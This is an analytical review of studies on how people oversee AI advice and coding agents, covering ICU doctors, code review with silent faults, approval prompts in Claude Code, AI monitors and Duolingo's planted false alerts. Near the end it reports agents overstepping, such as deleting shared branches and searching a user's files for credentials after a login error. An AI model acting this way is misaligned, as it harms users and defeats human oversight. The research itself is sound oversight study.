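At work, the juniors might well have asked for help less often. In the simulation, a researcher asked them twice about every patient whether they would like help, so they didn't have to think of asking, find out who was on call, wake that person up or explain the case. *'It's a Cultural Expectation...' The Pressure on Medical Trainees to Work Independently* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009) reports that medical trainees are reluctant to ask for help unless they believe it is absolutely necessary. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*,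 a review of research on how junior doctors learn, says that trainees worry that asking inappropriately will lose them trust, autonomy or reputation, and that some are reluctant to contact seniors at night. Supervisors who complain about earlier calls discourage new ones, though perhaps only when the need for help isn't clear-cut, as will often be the case with doubtful AI advice.

This probably matters more on some wards than on others. *Conflict in intensive care units*, another review, reports that 71% of trainees were willing to raise a safety threat with a senior doctor. It also finds that the senior doctor's inclusiveness is the best predictor of whether staff feel safe speaking up on intensive care rounds, with no significant difference between professions. In a simulation, an actor playing the senior doctor could answer the phone patiently for half of the participants and irritably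 for the rest.

Even with all these obstacles removed, doctors didn't ask for help in six of the 13 cases in which they would have let an unsafe treatment run, presumably because they missed the first step, noticing that something was wrong. Making it easier to ask would do little to help them.

### The nurse who argued for the AI

For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind after the doctor had said whether they would stop the treatment. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe treatment but agreed to let it go ahead.

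Two successes in 38 attempts are compatible with a true rate of anything from under 1% to about 18%. The rate is also a little higher than two in 38 if we exclude the doctors who had already decided to let the treatment run and so had nothing to lose. The nurse was always the same person, reading from a script. A colleague the doctor knew and respected might have been more persuasive, and a clumsier one less so.

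The result still matters for how testers score escalation. Both juniors had noticed the danger and judged it correctly, but another person talked them out of acting. A test that stopped recording at the doctor's first decision would have counted them as successes. The nurse had raised the technology's benefits and limits and the legal position. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on these points could have prevented this, but they did not test one.

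### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore glasses with one camera facing forward and two filming their eyes. Printed codes around the room let software work out what each doctor was looking at. The researchers measured attention by counting fixations, which are moments when the eyes hold still on one spot. Researchers also use this kind of measure to study programmers who check AI-written code.

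The eye-tracking system worked for only 19 of the 38 doctors. Six of those 19 (32%) were senior, compared with 55% of the full group, so the results mostly describe juniors. Doctors made 37% more fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe (an average of 962 versus 704). They did not look noticeably more at the patient's chart or the monitor after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors didn't go back to the clinical information to work out why the AI might be wrong. They may be right, but the doctors had just spent several minutes studying the patient and may have remembered what they needed.

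AI developers often hope that explanations will help users spot bad advice. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they couldn't show what was wrong with an unsafe dose. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against explanations in general. Doctors rated the explanations fairly useful overall, at 3.2 out of 4, but their rating of an explanation was unrelated to how much they looked at it.

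Clinicians do sometimes return to the evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors to judge whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each participant read 24 X-rays with AI advice that was wrong for six of them. Their eyes moved between the advice and the X-ray more often when the advice was wrong. Half could also open a card with instructions on where to look on the X-ray. When the advice was wrong, this group switched between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 for the others. These results may differ from the sepsis ones because a doctor can remember a blood pressure reading but has to look at an X-ray again to check a faint shadow.

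Looking more did not guarantee a better decision. Participants with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% for those without it, but Han and colleagues don't treat this difference as an improvement in diagnosis. They caution that frequent switching can also reflect uncertainty or a demanding interface. *Clinicians' Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters* likewise notes that more or longer fixations on a screen can be a sign of high mental demand. A doctor who stares at an unsafe dose may therefore be suspicious, confused or surprised.

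Eye-tracking is more informative when people don't look at something at all. In the test with draft replies to patients, for example, it could have shown whether the doctors who missed the ketoacidosis had skipped the patient's original message.

### Extreme doses and an unhurried ward

Each doctor received six recommendations. The first was always safe, and two of the other five were unsafe. A real AI system that gave dangerous advice this often would not stay in use for long. In the simulation, 43 of roughly 98 requests for help after the advice concerned unsafe recommendations. If only 2% of recommendations were unsafe and doctors asked for help at the same rates as in the simulation, 1,000 recommendations would produce about 11 requests about unsafe advice and 353 about safe advice. Many of the 353 would concern difficult patients, so a senior on call would not necessarily consider them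 all a waste of time, but few would relate to an AI error.

Doctors also had no time pressure and no other patients to attend to. Those with eye-tracking data took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. Competing tasks made monitoring worse in the flight simulations of Parasuraman and colleagues, so doctors in the simulated ward were probably at their most alert. The decision was also a little unnatural, because intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it.

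The statistical tests treat the 228 decisions as if 228 different doctors had made them. This matters most for the comparison between juniors and seniors, because a doctor who tends to ask will ask about several patients. Even in the worst case, in which every doctor either always asked or never did, a gap as wide as 70% to 28% would arise by chance only about once in a hundred experiments. The comparison between safe and unsafe advice is less affected, since every doctor received both kinds and their habits largely cancel out. Han and colleagues used a method that allows for repeated answers from the same person, which would have suited this experiment too.

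Another problem is that the 76 unsafe decisions involved only six different mistakes, one for each patient, and all six were crude. Nagendran and colleagues say they chose extreme doses to find a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. On that reading, the 17% of unsafe recommendations that doctors let through is a minimum, and doctors would let smaller dosing errors through more often.

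Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested advice with more ordinary flaws. They gave 228 American critical care doctors up to six complex sepsis cases online, with recommendations from a real AI model. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the best options 56% of the time, compared with 47% for doctors without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the AI, they would have chosen one of the best options only 32% of the time.

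These doctors often adjusted the AI's advice instead of fully accepting or rejecting it. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, with slightly more or less fluid or vasopressor, and these choices were far more likely to be good than choices further away. But the doctors also chose the exact treatment the AI recommended much more often than doctors without advice did (27% compared with 8%), and there was no clear sign that they did so less when the advice was poor. Asking whether to stop the treatment would miss most of this behaviour. The doctors had no senior colleague to ask, so we don't know how often a plausible but inferior dose would lead a doctor to call one.

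## Programmers checking code with hidden faults

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 36 programmers recognise when AI-written code needs closer scrutiny, which is the step before calling for help, and records where their checking goes wrong. It can't show whether people call in a human, because the programmers could ask only the AI that had written the code, whereas the doctors in the mock ward could ask for a senior colleague.

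### Code that passed its checks

Each participant did six short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and changes code in the user's files. The agent edited the file without asking for approval, so participants judged finished work. Its code was correct in two tasks and visibly faulty in two, meaning that automatic checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, the code had a silent fault, which the checks didn't catch.

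Participants could hand in their code only after it passed the checks. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reread the task or question the agent.

In the billing task, for example, the agent had to work out what each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member with a £50 charge and a £50 refund would still appear to owe £50. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A programmer could find the fault by reading the code, or by testing a charge with an equal refund and realising that the answer should be zero.

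### Where the checking stopped

The tasks came in two rounds of three, with one of each kind per round, so every participant encountered two silent faults. This gave 72 cases, one of which produced no data. Dissanayake and colleagues traced the other 71 using logs, participants' messages to the agent and, where those were unclear, video. The table shows how many cases reached each stage.

| Stage | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Total (71 cases) |
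|---|---|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it, including by another route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

The last row adds two faults that participants fixed without a targeted check. According to the paper's text, they fixed both by reading and editing the code, but according to the diagram's caption, they fixed one of them through a generic check.

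In only six of the 43 misses, the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone. In 23, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five, the participant looked for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one. In another five, the participant produced output that showed the fault but didn't realise what it meant. In the last four, the participant recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

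Participants made extra checks in 92% of cases but fixed the fault in only 39%, so a manager who looked only at whether they checked would have been wrongly reassured. Deciding which checks were relevant took some judgement. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first on 75% of it, so the middle rows of the table are less certain than the last.

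Repair was the easier part, since participants fixed 26 of the 30 faults they recognised this way. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 917 students on an introductory programming course. The study's software planted bugs in code that an AI had written correctly. The students knew that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and failing tests showed them when the code was wrong. When a task began with a planted bug and students edited the code themselves, they got it working 92% of the time without going back to the AI. Because the tests revealed the bugs, this figure is weak evidence of how well people handle silent faults.

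A colleague could most obviously have helped in the four cases where a participant recognised a fault but couldn't fix it. In the five cases where the participant misread the evidence, a reviewer might have understood the output, but the participant saw no reason to send it. In the other 34 misses, the participant had no evidence to send. Some participants still had a good reason to ask for help, because they didn't understand the code. One reported understanding "the expected output but not all of the implementation" and accepting the code anyway after running the tests.

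Participants who rated themselves as beginners fixed about 17% of their silent faults, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, so these figures are rough. The less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident, which suggests that many would not have asked for help unprompted. But the junior doctors in intensive care wanted help with 70% of their patients when a researcher offered it. Adding a button that sends the code to a colleague would show whether programmers tend to ask for help.

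The overall rate of 39% also depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted. Nine of 12 participants fixed the code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed the scheduling code, which merged back-to-back classes because it treated two classes as overlapping if one began at the moment the other ended.

### Confidence is a poor guide

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they chose 4 or 5. In the second round, average confidence was 4.22 when they had fixed the silent fault and 3.94 when they hadn't. With these ratings, programmers told to consult a colleague whenever their confidence was 3 or lower would have sent only nine of the 43 faulty solutions for review.

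Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants wrongly suspected correct code, so we can't calculate how well participants told good code from bad. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, report how participants judged both correct and incorrect code in a simpler task. They showed 86 Python programmers AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result, and asked whether each was right. For a function that finds the items two lists have in common, only 10% noticed that the wrong assertion failed when an item appeared twice in the first list.

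Overall, the programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the wrong ones, which gives a *d'* of about 0.6. Intensive care doctors deciding whether to stop an unsafe treatment had a *d'* of 1.5, but they were judging extreme doses rather than subtle errors. The programmers' average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong. Experience made no clear difference, unlike in the experiment with silent faults.

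Help with checking can raise confidence without improving judgement. Some assertions came with a comment that left out part of what the code required. Average confidence was 4.25 with these comments and 3.99 with no comment, while accuracy was, if anything, lower with them (54% compared with 63%).

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a new display for checking a web-browsing agent's answers. The display listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had recorded as met. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, not a meaningful difference. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the old one. The ticks may have caused this, because some marked requirements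 that the agent had not met. Only 12 people took part, so the result is more useful as a warning to designers than as a measurement of the effect.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. In the experiment with silent faults, participants rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they fixed the fault and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings were useful mainly when compared with others from the same person. Someone who usually chose 5 hadn't necessarily checked more than someone who usually chose 3, so an employer couldn't apply one cut-off to everybody.

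### Time, pauses, eye movements and heart rate

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of that difference must come from repairing and retesting the code, which only people who find a fault have to do. The gap was smaller for the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study, who only had to judge assertions. They spent an average of 123 seconds on wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they missed.

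Time spent is less useful for comparing tasks. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where most found the silent fault, and 8.7 minutes on the scheduling task, where almost nobody did.

When participants fixed a silent fault, they spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with about 43% when they missed it. They may have used the extra time to read the code or think about unusual cases. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movements did not distinguish fixed faults from missed ones. Time without typing is harder to interpret outside a laboratory. One regular AI user whom the team interviewed before the experiment described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked, which a log would also record as time without typing.

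Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes. They made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed a fault than when they missed one (147, compared with 167). But among the 16 people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other, the rate was higher for the fault they fixed. The first result therefore probably reflects differences between people more than differences in how they checked.

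Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish fixed faults from missed ones either. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) compared students programming with and without AI and found no difference in heart-rate variability or skin conductance. Skin conductance was related to performance only when students worked without AI. Neither study supports using a watch to warn someone that they have stopped checking properly.

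### Better checking after feedback

Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make an extra check, as the table shows, but when they had produced evidence of a fault, they recognised it more often, in 19 of 20 cases compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed.

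Every participant had received the feedback and had some practice by the second round, so either could explain the change. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. That suspicion was reasonable in an experiment where the agent's first version was faulty in two-thirds of the tasks, but it might soon fade in a job where most of the code is fine. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving feedback to a random half of participants and testing everyone again some weeks later.

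### Does a visible failure keep people alert?

In the interviews before the experiment, one user recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". Dissanayake and colleagues wanted to know how long this added caution lasts. When a silent fault came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that a single success is enough to undo the effect.

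The evidence for this is weak. The 11 cases came from just six people. The 95% confidence interval for 1 of 11 runs from almost zero to about 41%, and the interval for 12 of 24 runs from 29% to 71%. Both would be wider if they accounted for most people contributing two cases. Both already include 39%, the rate at which participants fixed silent faults that came before the visible failure, so neither group clearly did better or worse than usual. A difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about once in 22 such experiments, and this was one of many comparisons the researchers made.

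The pattern doesn't quite fit the explanation, either. If the jolt had simply worn off, people should have gone back to fixing about 39% of silent faults, not 9%. Across all the cases, participants did about as well after a visible failure (40%) as before one. (These totals imply that the 12 should be 13, which makes little difference.)

Task difficulty also complicates the comparison. Only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups, and some silent faults were far harder to find than others. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but that adjustment relied on results from about 12 people per task. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive. A better experiment would randomly vary how many correct tasks follow a failure. It would need about 80 silent faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%, or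 more if each person handled several.

### From short tasks to real projects

Each task involved a single function, and nobody lost money when a participant missed a fault. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem to need as much effort. Programmers may check more carefully when their own project is at risk. But they also have far more code to check, without researchers recording their eye movements and keystrokes.

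*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of how people use coding agents in practice, found that in 41% of sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the code users saved to their projects. The agents rarely signalled uncertainty, so users usually had to find reasons for doubt themselves. Experienced users seem to know this is a problem, since 13 of the 21 surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) named subtle bugs that pass review among their leading concerns.

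### Wrong suggestions planted in code completion

Code completion tools suggest the next piece of code as the programmer types, and pressing Tab accepts it. Because the suggestions are short and frequent, testers can plant wrong ones during normal work. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Tab or Not to Tab* with 55 students on a first-year programming course, who had an hour to solve one problem. The tool occasionally offered a deliberately wrong line, such as one that reduced a counter that should have increased. The students did not know about these "attention checks" beforehand. An ethics board had approved the deception because a warning would have defeated the purpose.

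Students failed a check if they accepted the wrong line, either with Tab or by typing it out, and didn't change it straight away. Anything else, including ignoring the line, counted as a pass. Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab tended to fail more checks, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. Students who looked at suggestions for longer failed slightly fewer, but that correlation (−0.26) was weak enough that chance could explain it.

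The stronger correlation arises partly because anyone who accepts nearly every suggestion will also accept nearly every wrong one. Suppose one student accepts 80% of the ordinary suggestions and 40% of the wrong ones, while another accepts 20% of each. The second student fails half as many checks but has a *d'* (a measure of how well someone tells good suggestions from bad) of 0, compared with about 1.1 for the first. Hutchison and colleagues logged students' responses to both kinds of suggestion, so they could calculate *d'* for each student.

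Passing a check also doesn't prove that the student noticed anything wrong. On average, students ignored 36 suggestions and accepted 18, and a student busy typing their own line would pass without reading the wrong suggestion. A student can also fail a check and still catch the fault, by accepting a wrong line, running the program and then correcting it. Students who ran their code more often failed more checks, perhaps because some preferred to accept first and test afterwards.

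Even with better scoring, these checks would measure only the first step towards escalation, because hardly anyone would call a colleague about a counter that goes the wrong way. To find out whether programmers ask for help, a tester would have to plant a more serious fault, such as a change to how the program stores passwords, and give them someone to send it to.

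## A dangerous command placed in an approval prompt

A programmer who accepts a wrong line of code can still catch it before anyone runs the program, but when an agent runs commands itself, there may be no time to catch a mistake. The agent could delete files, upload a password or alter a live database within seconds, and the finished code might show no trace of it. Many coding agents therefore ask the user's permission before they act.

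Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, does this in its manual mode. It runs many read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, without asking, but shows an approval prompt before most others. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation gives a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command, `npm test`. The user can approve the command once, approve it and not be asked again about that kind of command, approve it and switch to automatic checking, or refuse it. The second option saves a rule that also covers later sessions on the same project. A user who refuses can add a comment, which goes to the agent as the reason.

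None of these answers sends the command to another person, though teams can add that step themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and half said they required additional human review for high-risk changes. But to get a colleague's opinion on a command, a developer still has to notice something wrong and wait to approve it while they ask.

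An approval prompt protects only users who read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A user who read the delete command could have asked which branches it covered, but one who pressed Enter out of habit would have authorised the deletion.

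### One swapped command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people stop dangerous commands when asked to approve them. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for coding sessions in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous.

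Of the 1,053 participants, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 12% to 16%. Each person was tested once, so the estimate needs no correction for repeated answers from the same user. Using only one swap also keeps the test a surprise, since someone who has just caught a dangerous command will probably read the next few prompts more carefully than usual.

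Anthropic's automatic check, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Participants refused only six commands that the check would have allowed. Anthropic, which sells the product, used this result to support making the check the default for new sessions on most of its plans.

The 910 approvals may have had different causes. Some participants probably never read the command. Others may have read it without understanding it, or understood it and decided that it couldn't do any harm in a test environment. A plainer description would help participants who didn't understand the command, but not those who never read it. Anthropic's post reports no interviews after the sessions, though asking each participant a single question would have taken about a minute.

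Because each person had one trial, the study also can't show whether about 14% of people reliably catch dangerous commands or whether everyone catches about one in seven. If some people are reliable, an employer could have them approve the riskiest actions for everyone else. Testing the same people two or three times, some weeks apart, would help settle this.

To test escalation, researchers could add a fifth answer that forwards the command to a colleague. Some people who had doubts but approved anyway might choose it, because refusing means interrupting the work on a suspicion. Others might forward every command they didn't understand, so the researchers would also have to count how often people forwarded safe commands.

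### Fewer refusals after many prompts

About 17% of participants who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. A likely explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequences. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey that followed, 34% of 107 respondents said they had become less careful with prompts over time.

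But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the swap. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been different from the start. Someone who clicks yes without reading gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads each one. Suppose that, throughout the session, careful participants refuse 40% of dangerous commands and hasty ones refuse 2%. If careful people make up 39% of those who get the command early and 8% of those who get it after 50 prompts, the refusal rates will be 17% and 5%, even without habituation.

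Choosing the moment at random wouldn't fully solve this problem, because people with short sessions would never reach a dangerous command placed late. Researchers would have to give everyone the same number of prompts, say 80, and randomly place the command in either the 5th or the 75th.

The size of the late group also matters, but Anthropic doesn't give it. If 100 people saw the command after 50 prompts and five refused, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If only 40 people saw it and two refused, the rate could be as high as 17%, the same as the early rate.

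*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives little support for the prediction that, if habituation is the cause, asking users for approval less often should help. In its experiment, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assistant's job, and seven, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond it.

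People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the seven that went too far. For a second group, an AI model let eight routine actions through and asked about the other ten. This group approved 46% of the same seven. A third group wrote their own rules beforehand but mostly chose "ask". They saw about 11 prompts each and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

Perhaps people assume an assistant that asks less often has already filtered out the bad requests, though Yan didn't test this. Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison with that group. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out habituation over a working day.

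### How often people refuse safe commands

Anthropic doesn't report how often participants refused ordinary commands, so we can't calculate *d'*, which measures how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of safe commands, *d'* was about 0.8. If they refused 14%, it was zero, and the 143 refusals would reflect only a habit of refusing one prompt in seven, dangerous or not. A rate that high seems unlikely, given how rarely people refuse prompts in real use. The vendor may well have recorded the answers to ordinary prompts too, and if so, Anthropic could publish the refusal rate.

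Yan's experiment provides both rates, as does one by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked each of 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions by an AI agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. One group of 20 saw a conventional prompt with a short description. Another group of 20 also saw the exact details of the action, the restriction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps.

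| Test | Prompts per person | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 for some | 13.6% | Not reported | Unknown |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |

People in these two experiments refused bad actions far more often than Anthropic's participants did. They only had to review actions, and between 39% and 50% of those actions were bad. Anthropic's participants also had coding work to do and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to a normal working day. Competing work had a similar effect in the flight simulations of Parasuraman and colleagues. But the people, actions and prompts all differed between the approval studies, so the gap could have other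 causes.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues also shows that reading a prompt isn't always enough. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. Both the recipient and the action are allowed, but a short prompt wouldn't reveal that the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

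People who saw the full log refused more of the bad actions, but they took a median of 39 seconds per decision, compared with 16 seconds for the short prompt. That would add about 19 minutes over 50 prompts, so busy programmers probably wouldn't keep reading the log. A third group saw the same facts with a summary of the action's combined effect next to the buttons. They refused 76% of the bad actions and took 33 seconds, though chance could explain the gain in refusals over the full log.

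### A test environment with nothing to lose

Anthropic's participants weren't working on their own code, and a dangerous command couldn't destroy anything they cared about, so approving one was less careless than it would have been at work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which suggests that the setting affects what people approve. On the other hand, Anthropic's participants knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

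Real stakes may also improve review less than an employer would hope. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven kinds of action. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users of agents may both hear about more problems and approve more freely, but the link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

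Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably more careful with approval prompts. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could be due to chance.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Respondents may have overstated their care. If Anthropic's participants had been as careful as those respondents said they were, far more than 14% should have refused a clearly dangerous command. The comparison is only rough because the people and settings were different.

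The result also depends on which commands the researchers used. Anthropic calls them clearly dangerous but doesn't say how many there were or who judged them dangerous. In Yan's experiment, the choice of action made a large difference. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have been glad of the phone call, even though it counted as overreach.

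Dangerous commands in real work may be harder to recognise than one planted for a test. In the March post, Anthropic says that an agent's harmful actions can look like reasonable problem-solving. In one example, an agent hit a login error and began searching the user's files for other credentials. Someone eager to finish the task might well approve that. A command the researchers wrote in advance probably has less to do with the task and so stands out more. If so, 13.6% would overstate how often people stop dangerous commands in real work.

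In a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts the finding and says that "confirmation fatigue is real". He also points out that the automatic check would still have let through 11% of the commands. No independent group seems to have repeated the study by early December 2026. A close replication would need the commands and the number of prompts each participant had seen.

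### Approvals and interruptions in real use

Usage logs avoid the problem of artificial stakes because they record people's own work. According to Anthropic's August post, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people examine plans more closely than prompts. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A programmer may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, whereas they usually want the agent to run the tests when a prompt requests permission for it.

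Approval rates can't show how well people review, because harmful actions are presumably rare. Suppose an agent asks for permission 10,000 times and 20 of the actions would do harm. One group of users refuses 18 harmful actions and 282 harmless ones, while another refuses one harmful action and 299 harmless ones. Both groups approve 97% of prompts. If users went from catching all 20 harmful actions to catching none, with no other change, the approval rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. Anthropic had put the rate at 93% in March. The increase since then could mean that people read less, that agents requested fewer harmful actions, or that the company counted differently.

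To learn more from the logs, someone has to judge the approved actions too. If 20 in 10,000 prompts are harmful, they would need to judge about 22,500 prompts to measure a refusal rate of about 14% to within ten percentage points.

Anthropic did something like this on a narrower set of records. It had an AI model rate the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checking. So harmful actions do get past people in real work, but these figures don't show what share does, because they leave out the harmful actions that users refused. Flagged sessions also aren't typical, and the safety systems may flag different things in the two modes.

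The 97% also leaves out much of what agents do. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. Users in those sessions have no prompt to refuse, even if they are worried by what the agent is doing.

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an analysis that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have switched from approving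 each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That may be a sensible way to work, and a test that counted only refused prompts would miss it. But many interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching the agent also can't prevent a deletion that takes less than a second.

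New and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, says that the interruption figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. If the approval figures do too, anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the beginning, while more cautious people used it less or gave it up. Anthropic could check this by following the same people from their first session. But to find out whether users' interruptions stop harmful actions, someone would have to plant such actions, safely disabled, in the users' real work without telling them when.

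## False alerts planted in live exam review

Duolingo runs an online exam, the Duolingo English Test, which universities use in deciding whom to admit. An AI system alerts human reviewers to possible cheating. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) reports that Duolingo planted false alerts in its reviewers' live work without telling them, attaching the alerts to recordings of people who seemed to have done nothing wrong. In the first of two studies, reviewers upheld about half of these alerts, an unflattering result for Duolingo, where all three researchers work.

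### The alert and the evidence

People take the exam alone at home while cameras and software record them, and reviewers watch the recordings afterwards. The software blocks pasting, so anyone who wants to use a chatbot's answer has to type it out, which Duolingo calls copy-typing.

The detector measures how long each key is held down and the time between keys, because people type with a different rhythm when they transcribe a text than when they compose one. It doesn't use the content of the response. In *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025), it caught 41% of copied responses when set to flag 1% of honest ones. Its alerts come without an explanation, so a reviewer can't check why it flagged a response.

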